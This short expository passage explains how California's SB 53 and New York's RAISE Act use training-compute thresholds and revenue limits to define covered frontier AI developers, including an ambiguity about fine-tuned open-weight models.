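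American state laws on frontier models also rely on the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The computation total includes both the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer. It is somewhat unclear how this applies to a small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model already above the limit. Even a ten-example job would qualify if the original developer's computation counts towards the company's total, but almost no fine-tuning job would if only the company's own computation counts. Either way, a company below the revenue limit would not have to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is also aimed at large developers.
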